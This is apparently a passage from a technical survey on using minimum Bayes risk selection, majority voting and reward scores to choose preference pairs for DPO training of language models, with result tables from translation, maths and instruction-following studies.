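$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h=y\}\big]=\pi(h\mid x).$$

The estimate from samples is the fraction of them equal to $h$, so MBR becomes majority voting. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove the same result for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers and note that the remaining risk is one minus the winning answer's share of the samples.

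Exact matching can't rank whole texts like the five candidates, which all differ and would therefore tie. It works when a program can extract a short final answer, as in mathematics. Self-consistency, a 2022 method, samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, use the votes to build preference pairs. For each maths problem, they sample $k=8$ solutions and count how many reach each final answer. The chosen solution is a random one with the most common answer, and the rejected solution has the least common answer. They keep a pair only if the winning answer has at least half the votes, a threshold they raise in the second round. Each pair then gets the weight

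$$w=\frac{V(y_w)-V(y_l)}{k},$$

where $V$ is the number of votes. The weight multiplies the pair's whole loss, which is DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen solution. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss therefore uses the size of the gap between the two answers.

Suppose A, B and C reach the same final answer and D and E each reach a different one. The votes are 3, 1 and 1, which passes the threshold, and the weight is $(3-1)/5=0.4$. The chosen solution is one of the paraphrases A, B and C. D and E tie for last place, so each is equally likely to be the rejected one.

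Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B for two rounds, adding new problems that a model had written. These are the shares of test problems solved with a single answer each. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH harder competition problems:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Highest- against lowest-reward pairs | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
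| Self-consistency pairs | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs labelled with the known correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Known answers plus self-consistency pairs | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Preference pairs chosen by self-consistency voting worked almost as well as pairs chosen using the correct answers. They also worked better than pairs chosen by the reward model, even though that model had trained on problems from both datasets. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles unfamiliar to the reward model, self-consistency pairs raised accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%, while reward-based pairs left it at about 11%. The training used ZebraLogic's test puzzles, without their solutions, so this gain doesn't show how well the model would do on new puzzles.

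Raising the threshold gives fewer but more accurate pairs. On MATH, requiring only 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs and a score of 15.4% after one round. Requiring half gave 1,800 pairs and a score of 17.4%. Requiring 70% left fewer than 700 pairs, and the score fell to 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's. The weights added 2.5 points on GSM8K in the first round and 1.3 in the second.

*Position* (2026) argues for consistency as a much wider training objective. It proposes optimising relations among groups of a model's outputs, which often requires no outside source of truth.

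### What counts as agreement

For longer answers, MBR needs a utility function that recognises partial agreement:

- Word overlap, as in the ROUGE metrics, is cheap but misses paraphrases. Two summaries that differ only by the word "not" also look almost identical.
- Embeddings turn each text into a vector, so that a program can measure the angle between two texts. BERTScore does this token by token, while other methods use one vector for the whole text.
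- Learned translation metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given a reference.
- A judge model reads the prompt, a candidate and a reference, and grades the candidate.

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared several of these on five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 30 answers per prompt and measured the gain over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. GPT-4o judged the results:

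| Selection | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE-1) | +1.3 points | +0.11 |
| MBR, BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR, whole-text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Best-of-30, Prometheus judge without references | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, Prometheus judge with pseudo-references | +3.6 | +0.28 |

Word overlap did about as well as BERTScore, and whole-text embeddings did worse than either. Wu and colleagues suspect these embeddings are too coarse to distinguish answers with nearly the same meaning. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus judge did best and improved even the 70-billion-parameter models.

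All six judges tested on MT-Bench were more useful with pseudo-references than without them. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, best-of-30 gained 0.06 and MBR gained 0.41. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may grade better with a reference to compare against, or that averaging many grades may smooth out their mistakes. The comparison can't separate these explanations because MBR also used far more computation, with 870 gradings per prompt if each answer is compared with the other 29, against 30 for best-of-30. Having the judge grade each answer 29 times without a reference, with some variation between gradings, would have been a fairer test.

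A judge also changes what MBR measures, because it can give a candidate a high grade for being better than the reference, whereas a similarity metric can only reward resemblance. If the judge graded D highly against A, B and C, D could win without resembling any of them.

### The number of comparisons

A reward model scores 64 candidates in 64 evaluations, while MBR needs 2,016 pairwise comparisons, or 4,032 if the utility isn't symmetric, as with a judge. These comparisons are only run once to build a dataset, but across tens of thousands of prompts they can take more compute than sampling the candidates.

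One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to use fewer pseudo-references than candidates. Eikema and Aziz compared each of 1,005 candidates with 100 pseudo-references, which takes 100,500 comparisons. This gave better translations than comparing 405 samples with one another, which takes 164,025.

They also proposed a coarse-to-fine version, in which a utility function that takes little compute narrows the candidates before one that takes more selects the winner. For 64 candidates, a builder could use word overlap to find the ten most typical and have a judge compare each of those with 20 pseudo-references. That takes 200 judge calls instead of 4,032. The first round must not discard the best answers, though, and D would fail almost any first round that rewards typical wording.

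With embeddings, there is an exact shortcut. If $e(y)$ is the embedding of an answer, scaled to length one, the similarity of two answers is the inner product of their embeddings. The average similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e(h)\cdot e(y_i)=e(h)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e(y_i)\right).$$

A program can average the embeddings once and compare each candidate with that average, so the computation grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$.

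Tomov and colleagues go further and take the average itself, rescaled to length one, as the best answer. When the answer is a list, their best answer contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples, even if no sample matches that list exactly. This works when a program needs only the list or the vector. A preference pair needs text, preferably text that the model is likely to write, so the builder still has to choose among the candidates.

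### When most samples share an error

Agreement is a good guide to quality if correct answers resemble one another and wrong ones differ. Prasad and colleagues found this largely true on their reasoning tasks, where an answer's share of the votes correlated with its accuracy at 0.8. When most samples share an error, minimum Bayes risk selection ranks that error above the correct answer.

Samples from one model are especially likely to share errors. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe this with an effective sample size. If $K$ models each give $M$ answers, and errors within a model have a correlation of $\rho$, the pool is worth

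$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{KM}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With one model and a correlation of 0.5, 64 samples are worth about two, and no number of samples is worth more than that.

Suppose a single model is wrong 10% of the time on average, again with a correlation of 0.5, and its wrong answers to any given prompt are all the same. The statistical model of Fang and colleagues then implies that most samples are wrong for about 8% of prompts, however many the builder draws, so voting would only reduce the error rate from 10% to about 8%. Fang and colleagues recommend combining different models, but that gives up the advantage of training a model on its own answers.

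One test of MBR used pools of eight answers, half from Llama-3.3-70B and half from Gemini-2.0-Flash, with a utility that combined embeddings and word overlap. On TruthfulQA, 80.3% of the selected answers were both true and informative, compared with 69.5% for greedy decoding. This is surprisingly good because TruthfulQA's questions are chosen to produce shared errors by inviting common misconceptions, although drawing answers from two model families may have helped.

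On questions about interpreting legal clauses, MBR selected a correct answer 54.2% of the time, compared with 35.1% for greedy decoding. The pool contained a correct answer for 69.7% of the questions, so for about one question in six, MBR did not select a correct answer that was available because too few other candidates agreed with it.

### When there are several good answers

A prompt can also have good answers of different kinds. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks a support model for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six samples, three are emails, two are lists of steps, and one mixes the two. MBR with BLEURT picks the mixture, even though it is the only answer that breaks the instruction.

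In an invented example, two answers in the same format have a similarity of 0.8, an email and a list have a similarity of 0.2, and the mixture has a similarity of 0.6 to every other answer. The mixture's average similarity to the other answers is then 0.60, compared with 0.52 for each email and 0.40 for each list. The mixture has the highest average because it is moderately similar to all the others, even though each of them is more similar to another answer in its own format.

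To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues generated 350,000 answers to 3,000 prompts, deliberately varying their purpose, emotion or format. They then checked whether MBR's pick from the whole pool was also the one it would make from answers of the same kind alone. This was true 36.3% of the time with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. They tried three changes to the utility function:

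- A cut-off ignores any similarity below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 in the router example, the mixture's average falls to zero, and an email wins with 0.32.
- Clustering groups the answers by kind and applies MBR only within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply each similarity by a second one, from a model trained to recognise the kind of answer.

Clustering and structure embeddings raised the two figures by 28 to 39 percentage points, while the cut-off added only 6 to 12.

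The evidence for better answers in ordinary use is weaker. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the cut-off raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by Prometheus. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so the gain is 11 answers, and the multi-turn test showed a loss of one. Eikema and colleagues also did not find that the changes helped more on prompts with more varied answers, although their explanation suggests they would.

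These changes stop MBR from choosing a compromise between groups, but they still favour the largest group. In the running example that group is the three paraphrases, so MBR still would not select D.

### Adding agreement to a reward

A builder who doesn't fully trust either the reward model or the majority can combine them. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the candidate with the highest value of

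$$r(x,y)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(y,y_i).$$

They write the weight $\lambda$ as $\beta$, but it is neither the sampling beta nor the loss beta. A weight of zero gives best-of-N, and a very large weight gives MBR. Using the averages from the similarity table:

| Weight $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D | E | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.60 | D |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.95 | −0.33 | D |
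| 5 | 4.06 | 3.90 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 0.78 | A |

The choice switches from D to A at a weight of about 2.3. This avoids a mistake if the reward model overrates D by a full point, but discards the best answer if D is the best.

The agreement term plays the same role as the KL penalty in preference training, but Jinnai and colleagues show that it corresponds to the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the least total cost of moving one distribution's probability onto another, where the cost of moving from one answer to another is minus their utility. A policy that always gives answer $y$ has all its probability on $y$, so the only way to match it to the $N$ samples is to move $1/N$ of the probability from $y$ to each sample. The total cost is minus the average utility of $y$, so MBR selects the answer with the smallest distance to the samples.

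This distance accounts for meaning, while KL divergence treats "I will do it" and "I'll do it" as unrelated outcomes. When Jinnai and colleagues replaced the agreement term with a KL penalty, the method did not improve on best-of-N in most cases.

The combination was tested with three reward models whose rankings correlated only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus, a stronger reward model. On general instructions, helpfulness and harmlessness, Eurus scored the combined method's selections above those of both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. The weaker models gave these selections lower rewards, as one would expect if the agreement term filters out answers they overrate. DPO also produced better models when these selections were the chosen answers and the lowest-reward candidates were the rejected ones than it did with best-worst pairing.

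The best weight ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the task, partly because reward models use different scales. About ten prompts were enough to find a good weight, but only if a more trustworthy scorer was available to check the results. Jinnai and colleagues used Eurus both to set the weight and to judge the outcome, which gave the combined score information that best-of-N didn't have.

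## What do models learn from pairs ranked by minimum Bayes risk?

Choosing an answer by minimum Bayes risk takes dozens of samples and hundreds of comparisons, which is too slow for most products to do for every question. Instead, a builder can run the selection once on a few thousand prompts and train the model on the results, hoping that the model's first attempt will then be about as good as the answer that selection would have found. Translation researchers were already doing this in 2023.

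### Training on the winners alone

The simplest version trains only on the winning translation. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, sampled 256 German translations of each English sentence, chose the one with the highest average BLEURT score against the others, and fine-tuned a small translation model on these winners. For comparison, they also chose translations by quality estimation (QE), which is best-of-256 selection with a translation metric as the reward model. The metric is learned and scores each translation using only the source sentence.

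They measured the results with COMET, which neither rule had used for selection:

| Training translations | Chosen by MBR | Chosen by QE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, 30,000 sentences | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| The model's own, 200,000 web sentences | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| PaLM 2's, web sentences | 63.5 | 62.3 |

The model scored 57.8 with beam search before this training. Fine-tuning on its own beam-search translations lowered the score to 57.1, so the gains came from the selection, not from further training on its own text. Fine-tuning on human translations of the 30,000 sentences gave 61.0, which was better than fine-tuning on any of the model's own translations but worse than fine-tuning on those from PaLM 2, a much larger Google model that had learned from the same human translations.

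MBR lost to QE when the samples came from the small model and won when they came from PaLM 2. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that pseudo-references help only if they are good enough to stand in for real ones. A weak model's samples contain many errors, and being similar to a bad translation doesn't indicate quality. If the researchers are right, MBR suits a model that is already fairly strong, which limits its use for building datasets from a model's own outputs. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only one language pair and the professional translators who checked the rankings saw only output from the QE-trained models.

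### Keeping the losers as well

At about the same time, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the whole ranking. They worked with BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, and BLOOMZ-mt, a version with extra training on translation. For each source sentence, they sampled 8 to 32 translations at a temperature of 0.7, ranked them by each one's average BLEURT score against the others, and turned the ranking into preference pairs for one pass of DPO. The method needs no reference translations, so any text in the source language can serve as training data.

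These results are for Chinese-to-English translation on a 2021 test set. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference.

| Model and decoding | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, beam search | 59.6 | 76.5 | 15.8 |
| BLOOMZ, MBR over 8 samples | 60.0 | 76.4 | 11.3 |
| BLOOMZ, MBR over 32 samples | 62.5 | 77.2 | 12.6 |
| BLOOMZ after training, beam search | 62.3 | 77.9 | 17.2 |
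| BLOOMZ-mt, beam search | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| BLOOMZ-mt, MBR over 32 samples | 63.4 | 78.3 | 14.3 |
| BLOOMZ-mt after training, beam search | 63.9 | 78.7 | 18.0 |

With ordinary beam search, the trained BLOOMZ roughly matched MBR over 32 samples on BLEURT and beat it on COMET. Its training pairs came from only eight samples per sentence, and MBR over eight samples improves BLEURT by just 0.4 points, so the trained model did considerably better than the procedure that made its data. One likely reason is that errors in the individual rankings partly cancel over many sentences, while what the good translations have in common remains. Another possible reason is that MBR has to pick one of several random samples, each with its own errors, whereas the trained model uses beam search. This would fit with MBR's BLEU score being lower than beam search's.

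The preferences also carried over to held-out sentences, where the model's margin between higher- and lower-ranked translations kept growing as training continued.

Training made one model's translations worse. Yang and colleagues ran DPO with French-to-English preference pairs on a version of BLOOMZ-mt that already had supervised fine-tuning on each language pair. The model then wrote overlong translations, and its BLEU score fell from 44.2 to 27.3 and its COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4. MBR decoding had raised this model's COMET score by only 0.3 points, and Yang and colleagues attributed the failure to the weak signal in the preference pairs. A builder can check for a weak signal before training by running MBR decoding on a small test set, and train only if it clearly beats the model's normal output.

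### Four ways to pair a ranked list

A ranked list of $N$ candidates allows many different pairs. In the running example, MBR ranks the candidates in the order A, B, C, D, E. Yang and colleagues compared four schemes, with these BLEURT scores on the same Chinese-to-English test:

| Scheme | Pairs in the example | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | (A, E) | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
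| Best, middle and worst | (A, C), (C, E) | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive | (A, B), (B, C), (C, D), (D, E) | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Consecutive with a stride | (A, C), (C, E) | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Yang and colleagues label these scores as BLOOMZ, but they match the main results for BLOOMZ-mt, which scored 60.3 before training. A stride of 2 skips every other candidate. The strides were 2, 4 and 8 for the three pool sizes, which gives three pairs per sentence each time.

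Consecutive pairs did worst, and with 32 samples they eliminated almost the entire gain, because neighbouring outputs can score almost the same. In the example, A's average similarity is only 0.01 higher than B's, so a fresh set of samples could easily reverse their order, but DPO treats (A, B) the same as (A, E). Neighbours get closer as the pool grows, so more of the labels are nearly random.

The loss itself may add to the problem. At the start of training DPO pushes equally hard on every pair. Write $h(y)$ for the log ratio between the policy and the reference model, as before. Summed over the consecutive pairs of one ranked list $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the push is proportional to

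$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big(\nabla h(y_i)-\nabla h(y_{i+1})\big)=\nabla h(y_1)-\nabla h(y_N).$$

Each candidate in the middle of the ranking is the winner in one pair and the loser in another, and at first the two effects cancel. The 31 pairs therefore start by pushing the model in the same direction as the single best-worst pair, but take 31 times the training computation. Later the effects stop cancelling, because lowering the loss requires a gap between every two neighbours. If each of the 31 gaps grew as large as the one that best-worst pairing aims for, the best translation would be 31 times as far ahead of the worst, and that could take the model a long way from the reference model.

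The differences among the other three schemes are probably too small to matter, because the strided scheme with eight samples scored 62.3 here and 63.3 in the test of the loss beta described next, apparently with the same settings.

### How far the loss beta lets the model move

The loss beta controls how strongly DPO holds the model to the reference. Yang and colleagues varied it for BLOOMZ-mt, using strided pairs from eight samples:

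| Loss beta | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

Lowering the loss beta from 0.9 to 0.3 raises BLEURT by three points, but COMET and BLEU fall well below their levels before training. Yang and colleagues noticed that small beta values made the model repeat itself, which BLEU and COMET penalize heavily and BLEURT evidently does not. BLEURT was also the utility function used to rank the pairs, so anyone who tracked only BLEURT would have chosen 0.3 and ended up with a worse translation model. A loss beta of 0.7, the value used for the main results, kept most of the BLEURT gain and improved COMET slightly.

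No human raters judged these translations. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work in which people preferred the translations that MBR selected with BLEURT. That work tested only selection, and a model trained towards BLEURT has more opportunity to exploit the metric.

### Pairs for general instructions

Translation has good automatic metrics, and correct translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another. Open-ended instructions have neither advantage. Wu and colleagues, who tested MBR with a judge model (see the previous section), also used it to build training pairs.

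The experiment started with the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, each fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5. Each model then went through three rounds of preference training. In each round, the current model wrote 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and Prometheus-2-7B graded every answer from 1 to 5, using each of the other answers in turn as a reference. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, and the model trained on these pairs using DPO with beta set to 0.1. A second set of models went through the same steps with best-of-N selection, where the same judge graded each answer once, without a reference.

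AlpacaEval 2.0 here gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, and the MT-Bench score covers the first turn of each conversation:

| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.18% | 8.24% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| SFT on 12,000 conversations | 6.35% | 9.40% | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| SFT model with MBR over 30 answers | 9.99% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
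| Best-of-N pairs, round 1 | 5.78% | 10.3% | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 3 | 6.40% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| MBR pairs, round 1 | 5.68% | 10.8% | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| MBR pairs, round 3 | 8.86% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After three rounds, training on MBR pairs gave better results than training on best-of-N pairs on both tests and at both sizes. With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval score has a sampling error of roughly one point. A 2.5-point lead would be modest evidence on its own, but all four comparisons favor MBR.

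After one round, models trained on the two kinds of pairs scored almost the same on AlpacaEval, and most of the gap appeared in later rounds. Each round samples from the model produced by the previous round, so a small advantage in the pairs may build up. Length may also contribute, because models trained on MBR pairs wrote longer answers after every round, while answer length barely changed for models trained on best-of-N pairs. AlpacaEval's length correction should remove most of this effect, but MT-Bench has none.

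Training on the MBR winners alone helped much less. After three rounds of supervised fine-tuning on them, the 7B model reached 6.48% on AlpacaEval and 5.51 on MT-Bench, about the same as the model trained only on 12,000 conversations. Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners was similarly weak in RS-DPO's experiments. Finkelstein and colleagues got clear gains from winners alone, but they used 256 candidates per sentence and worked on translation, where a model can learn a lot from one good translation.

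In three of the four comparisons, the trained models also beat the SFT model with a single answer, even when the SFT model used MBR over 30 answers at inference time. The exception was the 7B model on AlpacaEval, which fell short.

Volunteers also judged the 13B models. In 60 comparisons with the SFT model, they preferred the model trained on MBR pairs 28 times and the SFT model 6 times. The model trained on best-of-N pairs won 20 times and lost 7. Both kinds of training clearly helped, but the difference between them, eight wins in 60, could be due to chance.

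The gains were mostly in writing. On mathematical questions, the 7B model did not improve and the 13B model got worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, only about 0.1% of which were mathematical. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

### Why the MBR pairs were better

Wu and colleagues suggest that MBR may beat best-of-N because the judge sees a reference or because its grades are averaged. The training results can't separate these explanations, because MBR gave each candidate 11 grades against different references, while best-of-N gave it one grade with no reference. Grading each candidate once, against a single pseudo-reference, would be one way to test the value of a reference.

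Ties may also be part of the explanation. Prometheus gives whole grades from 1 to 5, so at least three of 12 candidates must share a grade, and best-of-N must often pick arbitrarily among several answers with the top grade. An average of 11 such grades can take 45 different values. A side experiment by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Best-of-30 selection with Starling, a reward model with continuous scores, gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench over greedy decoding, compared with 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus. Best-of-N selection apparently works without references or averaging if the scorer is good enough. But Starling may simply be a better judge of chat than Prometheus, and Wu and colleagues tested it only at inference time, so it is unknown whether MBR pairs would beat pairs from a strong reward model.

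The experiments show that not every measure of agreement works. When Wu and colleagues ranked the answers by word overlap, three rounds of training left the 7B model at 5.42% on AlpacaEval and the 13B model at 5.91 on MT-Bench, hardly above their starting points. Word overlap had given small gains when it was used to select answers at inference time, but it was too weak as a training signal, even though MBR averages it over the same number of references.

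The judge doesn't have to be a specialist. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with either Prometheus or its own chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the judge. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.55 with Prometheus and to 7.52 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pairing the best answer with the middle one and the middle one with the worst again made little difference. With these pairs, the 7B Llama 2 model scored 8.88% on AlpacaEval and 5.97 on MT-Bench.

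### Training data built with MBR in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly applied MBR-ranked pairs to tasks where good answers resemble one another. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B to mark the errors in a translation and label each one major or minor. For every translation, they sampled 256 sets of marks, ranked the sets by how well each agreed with the others, and ran DPO on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked sets.

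The choice of utility function also mattered. The standard measure of overlap is zero whenever the pseudo-reference marks no errors and the candidate marks any, even a minor one. Lyu and colleagues replaced it with a measure that gives each character a severity (1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one, 0 otherwise) and compares the two lists of severities. A candidate that marks four characters of a 40-character translation as a minor error scores about 0.95 against a pseudo-reference that marks none.

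Training raised the model's agreement with human rankings of translation systems from 0.820 to 0.857 when it gave a single greedy answer, slightly above the 0.848 that the original model reached with MBR over 256 samples. As with Yang and colleagues' translators, the trained model did at least as well as the selection it imitates. When Lyu and colleagues used the human marks as the reference for choosing among the same kind of samples, similarity to the human marks rose from 0.932 to 0.981, so the samples often included much better candidates that MBR did not select.

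A variant that needs less compute replaces the judge with embeddings. In *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 64 answers, clustering keeps only the largest group of similar ones, and the answers with the highest and lowest average similarity within that group form the pair. This is MBR with embeddings as the utility, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a softer form of majority voting. The clustering changes the pairs considerably. If A, B and C formed the largest group in the running example, the pair would be (A, C), which are paraphrases, and the poor answer E would not be the rejected answer.

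Jiang and colleagues tested semantic voting on translation and summarisation with six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It improved scores in nearly every setting, whereas two rival methods sometimes made the model much worse. For instance, when Llama-8B graded its own answers to supply the pairs, its French-to-English BLEU score fell from 24.3 to 11.5, while semantic voting raised it to 24.7. Semantic voting also built the pairs in 0.1% to 5% of the time the rival methods took. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers made almost every model worse than before training, so the ranking carried information about quality and the gains didn't come from DPO alone.

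The size of the gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen-1.5B went from 13.6 to 20.3 BLEU on French, but Llama-8B gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on each of the four languages. Weak models often write off-topic or garbled answers, and selecting for agreement is a good way to filter those out. It helps less when nearly all the candidates are sound. The results for the clustering step are consistent with this, since Llama-1B needed it and Qwen-1.5B did just as well without it.

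Agreement between programs should be measured by their behaviour rather than their text. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) scores each sampled program by how far its behaviour agrees with the others, builds pairs from the scores, and weights the DPO loss by the degree of consensus, much as Prasad and colleagues use vote weights for mathematics. The code-generation method drops problems on which the samples disagree too widely to trust any winner, and also those on which they all agree, because these provide no useful contrast.

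MBR has not become the default even in translation, where it has the longest record. For TranslateGemma, Google's family of open translation models, the developers had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate up to 10,000 training examples per language pair, choosing each translation from 128 samples with a reference-free QE metric (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). They picked the source sentences with a smaller version of this method, comparing one greedy translation with one random sample and keeping the sentences where the random sample improved most on the greedy one. Finkelstein and colleagues had found MBR better than QE when a strong model generated the candidates, so the developers may well have chosen QE to save compute, since MBR would have needed 16,256 comparisons per sentence instead of 128 evaluations.

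## Which two candidates should form a pair, and how many should be sampled?

After ranking the candidates by scores, votes or comparisons, a builder still has to pick two to train on. Most recipes pair the highest-ranked candidate with the lowest. The pair then depends on the size of the pool, because with more samples the best answer gets better and the worst gets worse. Xiao and colleagues found that, contrary to expectation, a bigger pool often doesn't give a better model.

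### Best-worst pairs from larger pools

They trained four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a version fresh from supervised fine-tuning and in its developer's own instruction-tuned version. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the samples, and each model went through DPO on best-worst pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates of the instruction-tuned Llama on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Samples per prompt | Win rate |
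|---|---|
| No training | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Going from two samples to five adds 13 points, but sampling more than five adds little or lowers the score. The paper's main comparison shows a drop from 48.2% at five samples to 42.0% at 400, but the 48.2% comes from another team's paper. In Xiao and colleagues' own runs, the drop is only 3.2 points, and with 805 prompts each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The finding is more credible because none of the other three models kept improving as the pool grew to 200.

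### Seven points on the reward distribution

To look for better pairs, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. They picked the answers closest to seven points: the minimum, $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$, $\mu+2\sigma$ and the maximum. Seven points allow 21 pairings, so they built 21 datasets for each model and trained 84 models in all.

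This needs a large pool of candidates, because in a small pool several points share the same closest answer. The five candidates in our running example have a mean reward of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.73. D is the closest answer to the top three points, C to the mean, and E to the bottom three. The 21 pairings of these seven points therefore give only three distinct pairs of answers: (D, C), (D, E) and (C, E).

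In most cases the best pair was $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu-2\sigma$. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 48.2% with this pair, but only 34.6% with $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu+\sigma$. No pairing made a model worse. A smaller repeat with 400 samples per prompt gave the results below. The gaps assume that rewards are normally distributed, in which case the best of 400 samples is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean.

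| Rejected answer | Gap to the best of 400 | Win rate | Gap to $\mu+2\sigma$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 5.9σ | 42.0% | 5.0σ | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 5.0σ | 49.1% | 4.0σ | 50.7% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 4.0σ | 48.3% | 3.0σ | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 3.0σ | 48.2% | 2.0σ | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 2.0σ | 42.3% | 1.0σ | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 1.0σ | 28.4% | – | – |

Two of these pairings have the same gap of 5.0σ, yet their win rates differ by almost ten points. So the width of the gap can't be what spoils best-worst pairs. The lowest answer itself seems to be the problem. Out of 400 samples it is probably a freak, perhaps cut off halfway or stuck in a loop, which the model would hardly ever produce again and can learn to avoid from some obvious feature. (Real rewards may have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, in which case the minimum lies further out than the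 table suggests.)

Rejecting an answer from above the mean also works badly, presumably because training then pushes down answers that are better than the model's average. When the chosen answer is the best of 400, it hardly matters which answer between the mean and $\mu-2\sigma$ is rejected, with win rates of 48.2%, 48.3% and 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues' results therefore support rejecting an answer from the lower half but not from the very bottom, although they call the position $\mu-2\sigma$ crucial.

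They also tried rejecting the answers closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ in pools of 200, which gave 44.1% and 43.6%, close to the minimum's 43.1%. This similarity is less informative than it looks because, with normal rewards, about three pools in four contain nothing below $\mu-3\sigma$. The closest answer is therefore usually the minimum, and the three datasets are largely the same.

### The best of all samples against the worst of five

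Xiao and colleagues ultimately recommend using the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$ when the pool is too small to estimate the distribution.

If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of five draws is not a close proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$. It lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ only 11% of the time. The expected minimum reaches $\mu-2\sigma$ at about 27 draws. The paper's appendix estimates extremes with $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which gives 1.79σ for five samples and may explain why five seemed enough. But this formula is an approximation for large $n$, and even for 200 samples it gives 3.26σ when the true expected maximum is 2.75σ.

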